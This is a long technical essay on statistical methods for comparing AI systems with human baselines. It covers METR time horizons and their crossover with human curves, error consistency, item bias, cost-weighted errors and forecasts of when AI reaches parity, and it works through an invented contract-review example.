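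METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier results, because at that rate a horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 40 hours in August.

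The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore describes work with a checkable result, not everything a researcher does in a week.

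### People fail too

A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds half of the time on two-hour tasks. It may still match people on longer tasks, because people fail too. The people METR timed often failed, either by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. A curve fitted to their attempts gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. GPT-5's was 137 minutes on the same tasks, so by this measure it was already ahead of them in 2025.

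Comparing the two 50% horizons isn't enough either, because the curves can have different slopes. Suppose the invented contract company times jobs that range from checking one clause to reviewing every contract a firm has signed. Its system has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and a slope of 0.8, and its lawyers have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.5, with natural logarithms. (All these numbers are invented.)

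| Length of the job | System succeeds | Lawyers succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 55% |
| 2.3 hours | 50% | 45% |
| 4.7 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 16% |

The system does better on short jobs and the lawyers do better on long ones. To find the length $t^*$ at which they are equal, set the exponents of the two curves equal, with $A$ for the AI system and $H$ for the humans:

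$$\beta_A(\log h_A-\log t^*) = \beta_H(\log h_H-\log t^*)$$

Collecting the terms in $\log t^*$ gives

$$\log t^* = \frac{\beta_A\log h_A-\beta_H\log h_H}{\beta_A-\beta_H}$$

For the invented company, this is (0.8 × 0.833 − 0.5 × 0.405)/0.3 = 1.545, so the curves cross at $e^{1.545}$, or about 4.7 hours. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and the side with the longer 50% horizon is better at every length.

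The crossing length, 4.7 hours, is twice the system's 50% horizon, but the system is not reliable at either length. At the crossing length, the system and the humans both fail on nearly two thirds of the jobs.

A longer crossing length doesn't always mean a better system. If the system's slope were 0.6 instead of 0.8, with the same 50% horizon, the crossing would move from 4.7 hours to 19.5. The system would do somewhat better on long tasks, but its 80% horizon would drop from 24 minutes to 14. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so when they are close, a small error in either one can change the result a lot.

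### The crossing length in METR's data

In early 2026, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applied this idea to METR's results. GPT-5's curve crossed the human one at about 4.5 hours. Across successive models, the crossing length had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. If both trends continued, the crossing length would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon would reach it in November 2030. (Both dates seem to count a month as about 730 hours, nights and weekends included. With 167 working hours they would come sooner.)

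The formula explains much of the difference between the two doubling times. If the slopes stay at 0.8 and 0.5, each doubling of the system's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing length by $2^{0.8/0.3}$, or about 6.3. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the crossing length doubles about every two and a half months. So the 1.9-month figure is not evidence that AI improved faster than METR had measured. It does show that AI can overtake people on long tasks sooner than a steady trend in the 50% horizon suggests.

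The rest of the difference comes from the slopes. AI models' success rates had been falling less steeply with task length in newer models, although the trend was noisy. If the AI slope reaches the human slope while the 50% horizon stays longer, the crossing length becomes infinite and the system is ahead at every length. For this reason, the analysis also fitted a hyperbola, a curve that can reach infinity on a finite date:

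| Human success assumed on 16-hour tasks | Projected date at which AI is ahead at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (from the curve fitted to METR's data) | September 2026 |
| 50% | December 2026 |
| 80% | April 2027 |

A statistical comparison strongly favoured the hyperbola over exponential growth for the crossing length, but according to the analysis, this result depends on which early models the data include. Extrapolating the slopes alone gave a much later date, around 2029.

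METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the analysis was nearly finished. The model's slope was 0.40 for each doubling of task length, compared with 0.38 for people, and its crossing length was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. As noted in the analysis, that number should not be taken literally. With a slope of 0.45 and the same 50% horizon, the crossing would have been at about 1,700 hours. Opus 4.5 was also slightly less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, which flattened its curve and accounts for part of its apparent lead on very long tasks.

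METR has played down its data on human success because the participants had weak incentives to finish the long tasks. A contractor who stops after five hours because the pay isn't worth it counts as a failure, but might have finished the same task in a job. If properly motivated people succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's crossing length would drop from 800,000 years to 36 minutes.

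The analysis replies that imperfect human data are still better than a fixed 50% threshold unrelated to what people can do. On METR's human curve, people would succeed on about 3% of month-long tasks, so it makes little sense to demand 50% from an AI system before calling it human level. This criticism of the threshold is right, but the 3% is an extrapolation to tasks that nobody attempted. Some month-long jobs are a series of easy steps that most professionals would complete, and others are like proving a difficult theorem. METR's data come from shorter tasks, so they can't show which kind of job the human curve describes at that length.

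With better human data, an evaluator could do without the crossing length and run a non-inferiority test on each range of task lengths. In the invented example, the system trails the lawyers by less than five percentage points on jobs of up to about 12 hours. A five-point margin would be too lenient for much longer jobs, because at 40 hours the lawyers succeed nearly twice as often even though the gap is only seven points.

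### How METR's choices affect the result

In March 2026, METR examined how much the horizons depend on its own choices. The mix of tasks mattered most. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length often change the result by a factor of two in either direction. The published confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from the shape of the curve or from the human times.

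METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail at them. A few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

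METR also checked how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted them best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. This is a serious problem for the crossing length, which depends on those separate slopes.

| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
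| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but changed most other models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. The drop came from the RE-Bench problems, which are all optimisation problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems in general, so METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

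The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because a task whose time is overestimated is more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of the best models.

To estimate how much noise in the task times affects the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A simpler correction, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

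Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours, although the typical person would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. It also found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

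The doubling time is much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, if stronger people took on the harder tasks, their recorded lengths would be too short. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether this happened.

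The growth rate also depends partly on the tasks. When METR moved to its January 2026 task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty for AI

METR's method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption by fitting a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, using data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.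 The flexible version also predicted results better than METR's.

A few unusual tasks can distort the relationship between length and difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models on such skills for safety reasons.

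The same post suggests that the logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee disagreed in the comments, noting that a different curve also gave an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' plain scores rising at a roughly constant rate. Small gains in score can then become large gains in time horizon. Another commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the tasks and GPT-5 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. Both figures correctly describe the same results, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as good an engineer.

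Two test-takers with the same horizon can also succeed on different tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many two-hour jobs, then, the outcome depends on the kind of task and a second attempt would end the same way, so a customer can't treat GPT-5's 50% success rate as its chance of success on a particular job.

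## What equal averages hide when errors differ

In the invented contract test, too, an average can hide large differences between kinds of task. Suppose that 300 of the 400 contracts are routine and 100 are unusual, with these scores:

| Invented test | Routine (300) | Unusual (100) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 79% | 91% | 82% |
| Lawyers | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| System's lead | −11 points | 41 points | 2 points |

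The overall lead was too small to distinguish from zero, but the gaps on each type of contract were large enough. Their 95% intervals run from about −15 to −7 points on routine contracts and from 30 to 52 on unusual ones. A test that compares only the averages would miss both gaps.

The winner depends on the mix. If a share $r$ of the contracts is routine, the system scores $91 - 12r$ and the lawyers score $50 + 40r$, in percent. The two are equal when

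$$r = \frac{41}{41+11} \approx 0.79$$

Whether an AI system outperforms people depends on the mix of tasks. Here, the system leads when less than 79% of the contracts are routine, and the lawyers lead when the share is higher. A customer whose contracts are 60% routine and one whose contracts are 90% routine can therefore correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same test. The 79% is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 86%, so a customer at 75% can't be sure which side is ahead.

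The company should choose the types before it sees the results. If it divided the contracts in 20 different ways, at least one would probably show a "significant" gap by chance.

### Do the errors fall on the same items?

Evaluators often don't know in advance which types of item will matter. They can still check whether people and the AI system fail on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It counts how often two test-takers are both right or both wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

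$$c_{exp} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, calculated as in the seizure study. In the invented test, the system and the lawyer are both right or both wrong on 78% of the contracts. The agreement expected by chance is 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20, or 69.2%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692), or about 0.29. A kappa of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a kappa of 1 means both make errors on exactly the same items.

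Splitting the contracts by type again changes the picture:

| Invented test | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 234 | 46 | 280 |
| Only the system right | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Only the lawyer right | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Kappa | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

On routine contracts, the system fails on 27 of the 30 that defeat the lawyer. On unusual ones, the errors are almost unrelated.

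The low kappa for unusual contracts partly reflects the difference in accuracy. The lawyer makes 50 errors there and the system makes 9, so they must differ on at least 41 contracts, and kappa can't exceed 0.18. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, discuss this limit and prove that a test-taker with a perfect score has a kappa of zero with everyone else. An AI system can therefore seem less similar to people on this measure just because it has become more accurate. To avoid this, they suggest picking items that people get right half of the time. Kappa then equals the share of items on which the AI system behaves as if it had copied the person's success or failure, whatever its own accuracy.

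Estimating kappa precisely also takes a lot of data. Even with 400 contracts, the 95% interval for the invented kappa of 0.29 runs from about 0.17 to 0.40. Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals around published comparisons of 52 vision models with people. The gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and image-recognition networks on the same hard-to-recognise images, such as outlines and silhouettes. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The networks' errors agreed with each other even more than people's errors did, but on two of the three kinds of image, agreement between the networks' errors and people's was close to chance. Newer vision models' errors agree more with people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between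 0.15 and 0.45.

Those figures mean little without the kappa between two people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, measured it for ten observers. The average over the 45 pairs was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. If two lawyers who read the same contracts had a kappa of 0.3, the system's 0.29 would mean that its errors match a lawyer's about as closely as another lawyer's do.

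Even a high kappa doesn't prove that two test-takers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps. A kappa near zero is more informative if the accuracies are similar and well below 100%. It suggests that the test-takers use different methods, because those who used the same method should find the same items hard.

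### Items that are harder for one side

Kappa gives one number for a whole test, whereas an analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) tests each item for a larger difference between AI systems and people than their overall abilities would predict.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure first puts test-takers into bands by their score on all the other items, then compares people and AI systems within each band. Suppose that 80 lawyers and 28 AI systems have answered an item about late-payment interest (invented numbers):

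| Score on the other items | AI systems right / wrong | Lawyers right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 / 2 | 20 / 20 |
| High | 18 / 2 | 30 / 10 |

In the low band, the AI systems' odds of a right answer are 3 to 1 and the lawyers' are 1 to 1. In the high band, they are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. The odds ratio is 3 in both, so the item favours AI systems even after matching. When the bands differ, the procedure combines them:

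$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/n_k}$$

Here, in band $k$, $a_k$ AI systems are right and $b_k$ are wrong, $c_k$ lawyers are right and $d_k$ are wrong, and $n_k$ is the total. By a common convention, an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5 counts as a large effect.

Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3RG$$

$R$ is the score on the other items, and $G$ is 1 for an AI system and 0 for a person. The item favours one group if $\beta_2$ differs from zero, and the size of the advantage depends on ability if $\beta_3$ differs from zero.

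Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied both methods to a 22-question chemistry test in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. The 931 high-school students averaged 71% and six chatbots averaged 76%, but their scores on individual questions differed widely. The chatbots always got question 20 right, compared with 55% of the students. On question 22, the chatbots scored 24% and the students 66%. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 questions, and logistic regression, with a stricter effect-size threshold, flagged 10.

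To see how many flags were false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times and reran the analysis. This is a good check on chance, but it doesn't correct for the small number of AI systems. The 120 chatbot answer sheets came from six chatbots run 20 times each, so they provide much less information than answer sheets from 120 different test-takers would, and the p-values are too small.

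A deeper problem is that the matching assumes the other items, taken together, are fair to both groups. Evaluators therefore often match on anchor items, a smaller set that they have reason to think fair. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) did this with translated questions in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages to put each language on the same scale as English. Then they tested whether each remaining item had become harder or easier, correcting for the number of tests.

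Choosing stable items is sensible, but it can't reveal a change that affects every item equally. If all contracts were harder for AI systems by the same amount, the data would look the same as if the systems were less able. The data also can't determine which items are fair. In the invented test, the system is 0.87 below the lawyers on routine contracts and 2.31 above them on unusual ones, measured on the logistic scale. If the routine contracts are used as anchors, the system is a weak reviewer and the unusual contracts are biased in its favour. Anchoring on the unusual contracts instead makes it an excellent reviewer, with the routine contracts biased against it. Both interpretations fit the data equally well. A multidimensional IRT model avoids the choice by giving each side two abilities, but then there is no single measure of who is better.

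*Position* argues that evaluators can't interpret AI systems' scores on human psychological and educational tests as they would people's until they show that the items measure the same thing in both. This requirement is right for a claim about legal ability, but too strict for a claim about the share of a customer's contracts that the system gets right, because the customer also needs the contracts that are oddly hard for AI to be reviewed.

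AI and human results on an item can also differ for reasons unrelated to the subject being tested. On one question in a physics test, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs, although 87% of students got it right. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) traces the failure to the wording of the English translation. Evaluators should fix or drop such an item if real tasks would not contain the same flaw.

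### Patterns that a person would be unlikely to produce

A person-fit statistic looks at one test-taker's whole set of answers, and measures how well it suits a model calibrated on people. One version, called infit, compares the squared surprises with their expected size:

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum_j (x_j-p_j)^2}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_j$ is the predicted chance of success. The expected value is 1.

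Take ten items calibrated on lawyers, five easy and five hard. A lawyer who gets six of them right would, on the Rasch model, have a 90% chance on each easy item and 30% on each hard one. If she gets all the easy ones and one hard one, her infit is 0.6. With four easy and two hard, it is 1.4. An AI system that gets two easy ones and four hard ones also has six right, and the Rasch model gives it the same ability. But its infit is 3.0, so the estimate is a poor guide to which other contracts it would get right. (All these numbers are invented.)

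*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) used person-fit statistics to look for students who had cheated with AI on multiple-choice tests. The statistics separated the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from those of people, but the results depended on how much AI cheating the data contained. This makes sense because AI answers in the calibration data change what counts as a normal pattern.

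An AI system's answers can also be too regular. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had a language model answer 14 questions about digital skills as 1,300 invented Koreans, matched by age, education, region and sex to a survey of 6,245 real adults. For 12 of the 14 questions, infit calculated across the simulated people was below 0.70, which means their answers were more predictable than a statistical model calibrated on human answers predicts. The simulated answers also missed the bottom of the human range. Among people over 60 with at most primary education, 86.3% of the real adults chose the lowest answer to every question about using a PC, but none of the simulated people did.

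### Is what is hard for people hard for AI?

IRT scales and time horizons both work best if the same tasks are hard for AI systems and people. The 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* found that models of the time failed more often on tasks people rated harder, but also made some errors on tasks people found very easy.

Later evidence that the same questions are hard for people and models comes mostly from comparisons within one subject. In *RIDE* (2025), human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.52 with language models' accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) concludes from earlier work that answers from several different models can help predict how hard a question will be for people.

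Other studies find little connection between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), models' accuracy on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, did not clearly fall as the questions got harder for people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of short answers, found that the answers on which human markers disagreed were not the ones that were hard for AI to mark. A strong model can produce such a result by getting nearly everything right, because the few remaining errors give little evidence about difficulty.

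Asking a model to estimate how hard a question is for students separately tests whether it understands what students find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the questions' actual difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the student data.

Simulated examinees have a similar weakness. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, asked each model to answer 15 fraction problems 536 times as a typical student would, and compared the results with those of 536 real students. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different answer patterns, compared with 267 from the students, and nearly two thirds of its answer sheets were entirely correct. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the problem difficulties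 estimated from simulated students had a correlation of 0.24 with those for real students. The correlation rose to 0.86 when each prompt listed which of five skills the student had mastered, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills also matched the real class.

So a model can imitate human difficulty when someone tells it what people find difficult. That helps test designers, but simulated people still can't replace a human baseline. Without the skill profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash's simulated students were on average 1.35 standard deviations above the real ones. If the contract company simulated its lawyers this way, the standard for matching them could be far too high or, with a weaker model, too low.

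*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the clearest example of difficulty reversing between people and models. It collected simple questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, that at least one leading model had failed at least once in four attempts. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across 19 categories (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models.

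The way the questions were chosen could explain part of this. To find a logic question that a leading model fails, a writer may have to make it fiddly enough to trip people too, whereas an ordinary photograph of overlapping keys is enough to make a model miscount. The correlation of −0.64 therefore describes questions picked to defeat AI, and it could be quite different over all simple questions. The studies suggest that human difficulty is a fair guide to AI difficulty within a subject such as mathematics, if the tasks range from easy to hard and the model still fails many of them. It is a poor guide when the tasks use different faculties, especially vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

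### The same question sixteen times

The main purpose of Humanity's First Exam is to measure how consistently models answer. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked every question six times and estimated the chance that a model would be right in all of 16 attempts, four at each question in a family. If a model is right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all right is

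$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

For a question with five right answers, this is 5/15, so an 83% success rate counts as only one third. The score for the family is the product of the results for the four questions.

| | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
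| One person (original questions only) | 90.8% | not measured |

Claude Opus 5.5 matches a person on average, but it would fail at least once in 16 attempts on more than a third of the families. This matters to anyone who wants to automate a simple step and stop checking it.

We don't know whether people would be more consistent, because each person answered a question only once and saw no variants. If people's errors were random slips, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. If each person always got a given question right or always got it wrong, the figure would be about 68%, which is still lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

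The 90.8% human score covers only questions that at least three of four people had solved. Before Kelly and colleagues applied this filter and a quality check, people scored 80.3%. The filter favours people over models, as does an earlier one that selected questions that models failed. The best models still scored higher than people despite these filters, which makes their lead more convincing, although most of them were released after the questions were written and the earlier filter used older models.

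The two scores together also show whether a model's errors are random or concentrated on certain questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 attempts right $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it fails every time. Giving it four attempts at a question instead of one raises its chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

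### What the errors cost

An average counts every error equally, but clients don't pay equally for them. Suppose that most errors in the invented test cost the client $2,000, but missing a clause that makes the client liable without limit costs $250,000. One of the lawyers' 80 errors is of this kind, and four of the system's 72 are. The average loss per contract is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\,c_i$$

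where $e_i$ is 1 if the review of contract $i$ is wrong and $c_i$ is the cost of that error.

| Invented test | Ordinary errors | Serious errors | Total loss | Loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 79 | 1 | $408,000 | $1,020 |
| System | 68 | 4 | $1,136,000 | $2,840 |

The system makes fewer errors than the lawyers but loses almost three times as much money. The five-point margin is based on the assumption that a wrong review costs about $5,000, whoever makes it. That is true of the lawyers, whose errors cost $5,100 on average, but the system's errors cost nearly $15,800. A margin in dollars would avoid this problem. If the system saves $250 a contract, its extra loss per contract must be below $250. In this test, the extra loss is $1,820.

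That figure is very uncertain because it depends almost entirely on five contracts. Its 95% interval runs from about −$900 to $4,600. Even with no serious errors in 400 contracts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean a hidden loss of up to $1,875 a contract. Evaluators can get a better estimate by testing many more contracts that contain dangerous clauses and weighting the results by how common such clauses are.

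For some decisions, a buyer who knows the total loss doesn't need to know the error profile. A company that reviews thousands of its own contracts, with a stable mix of contracts and losses it can easily absorb, should choose the cheaper option whether or not its errors look human. Measuring kappa and person fit would not improve the company's estimate of its costs.

But the company needs the error profile to predict that bill if its mix of contracts changes. In the invented test, a move from 75% to 90% routine contracts would turn the system's two-point lead into a deficit of nearly six points. A total also doesn't show who bears the loss, which matters to a client who has only one contract and can't average the loss over thousands. Two options with the same expected loss can also have very different chances of a disaster.

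### Errors shared by every copy

Suppose that 1,000 clients each have a contract with the same unusual clause. If each client hires a different lawyer, and each lawyer has an independent 10% chance of misreading it, about 100 clients get bad advice, give or take 10 or so. Now suppose they all use one AI system, which has a 10% chance of having learned the clause wrongly. The expected number of errors is still 100. But there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 1,000. (These numbers are invented.)

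The design effect also applies here, with clients in place of test answers. With 1,000 clients, the standard deviation of the total rises from about 9.5 errors when errors are independent to 300 when they are perfectly correlated. An insurer would charge more for the AI system even though its average error rate is the same as the human one.

Shared errors also make a second opinion from the same model much less useful. Running GPT-5.2 again on the mistranslated physics question would almost always have produced another wrong answer. A model from another company helps more, but not always. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and all the other variants together accounted for only 11 failed attempts. By contrast, *An Exam for Active Observers* found that its six models succeeded on largely different items. Overlap between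 models therefore has to be measured for each task.

One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds one can correct it for every client at once, whereas a thousand lawyers would each have to learn of the mistake.

### Pairing people with AI

Different errors are useful when people and AI work together. In the invented test, the lawyer and the system are both wrong on only 32 contracts, so together they would score 92% if they always recognised the right answer when either one gave it.

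No real pair would do that well. The lawyer and the system disagree on 88 contracts, and the system is right on 48 of them. If the lawyer picks the right answer in half of these disagreements, the pair scores 81%, less than the system alone. To beat the system, the lawyer has to pick correctly in at least 55% of them. At 75%, the pair scores 86.5%.

The company could instead give the routine contracts to lawyers and the unusual ones to the system. This would score 90% if the company sorted the contracts perfectly, and 88% if it sent a tenth of each type to the wrong reviewer.

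Error consistency helps to decide which contracts should have a person as the second reader. On routine contracts, the system would catch three of the first lawyer's 30 errors, while a second lawyer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would catch 27. On unusual contracts, the system would catch 45 of the first lawyer's 50 errors, and the second lawyer would catch 25. These figures are upper limits on the number of errors corrected, because a reader who catches an error still has to persuade the other.

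## Estimating when the crossover happens

A test compares people with one release of an AI system. New releases usually score higher, so evaluators also try to estimate when AI performance will pass the human baseline, or when it did. The usual method is to draw a trend line through the AI scores and a horizontal line at the human score, then read off the date when they cross. Both lines are estimates, so an error in either one changes the estimated date.

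### Dividing the gap by the trend

Forecasting is one of the best-documented cases. A forecaster gives a probability $f$ that an event will happen, and the Brier score is its squared distance from the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$B = (f-o)^2$$

An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

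In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, compared AI systems with superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The best AI systems trailed by 0.017 Brier points, and the best AI score had improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025. If $g$ is the gap and $s$ is the yearly improvement, the time to parity is

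$$T = \frac{g}{s} = \frac{0.017}{0.015} \approx 1.1 \text{ years}$$

Counted from October 2025, when one of the two leading systems made its forecasts, that is about the end of November 2026.

Now suppose that the gap has a standard error of 0.005 and the yearly improvement has one of 0.004 (both invented). For a ratio, the standard error is approximately

$$SE_T \approx T\sqrt{\left(\frac{SE_g}{g}\right)^2+\left(\frac{SE_s}{s}\right)^2}$$

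This comes to 0.45 years, so the 95% range is 0.25 to 2.0 years, or January 2026 to October 2027. Bastani and colleagues' interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027, so the invented errors are about the right size. An evaluator who treated the gap as exact would report 0.5 to 1.7 years, which is too narrow. If the superforecasters' true score were 0.005 better than their measured score, parity would come four months later at the same rate of AI progress.

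### Dates without an upper limit

The uncertainty extends further toward later dates than earlier ones, although the approximate range is symmetric. If the true improvement is 0.023 a year instead of 0.015, parity comes about five months sooner, but if it is 0.007, parity comes more than 15 months later.

A method named after the statistician Edgar Fieller deals with this by testing each possible date separately. After $T$ years, the expected remaining gap is $g - sT$. The interval contains every $T$ at which the data are compatible with a gap of zero:

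$$|g-sT| \le 1.96\sqrt{SE_g^2+T^2SE_s^2}$$

For the worked example, this gives an interval of 0.44 to 2.7 years, which now extends 1.5 years above the estimate and 0.7 years below it.

If the yearly improvement had a standard error of 0.008, it would no longer differ significantly from zero. Fieller's interval would then start about four and a half months in the future and have no upper limit, because the data could not rule out that AI had stopped improving. The approximate formula would hide this possibility by still giving an upper limit of 2.5 years.

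Both calculations assume that errors in the gap and in the trend are unrelated. If evaluators estimate both from one fitted line, a line that is too steep also makes the latest gap look too small. The two errors then shift the estimated date in the same direction, so the interval should be wider.

### Bootstraps and the choice of curve

A bootstrap avoids these formulas. The evaluator repeatedly resamples the questions, AI systems and people, refits the trend and recalculates the crossover date. The distribution of dates can be lopsided, and it reflects any correlation between the errors. Some samples will show no improvement and therefore no crossover. The evaluator should count these as "never" instead of discarding them. With a standard error of 0.008 on the trend, they would make up about 3% of samples. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of samples at the late end, so its upper limit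 would be "never", which agrees with Fieller's method.

Resampling can't show whether the evaluator has chosen the right curve. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give an example from March 2026. They introduced the Brier Index,

$$(1-\sqrt{B}) \times 100\%$$

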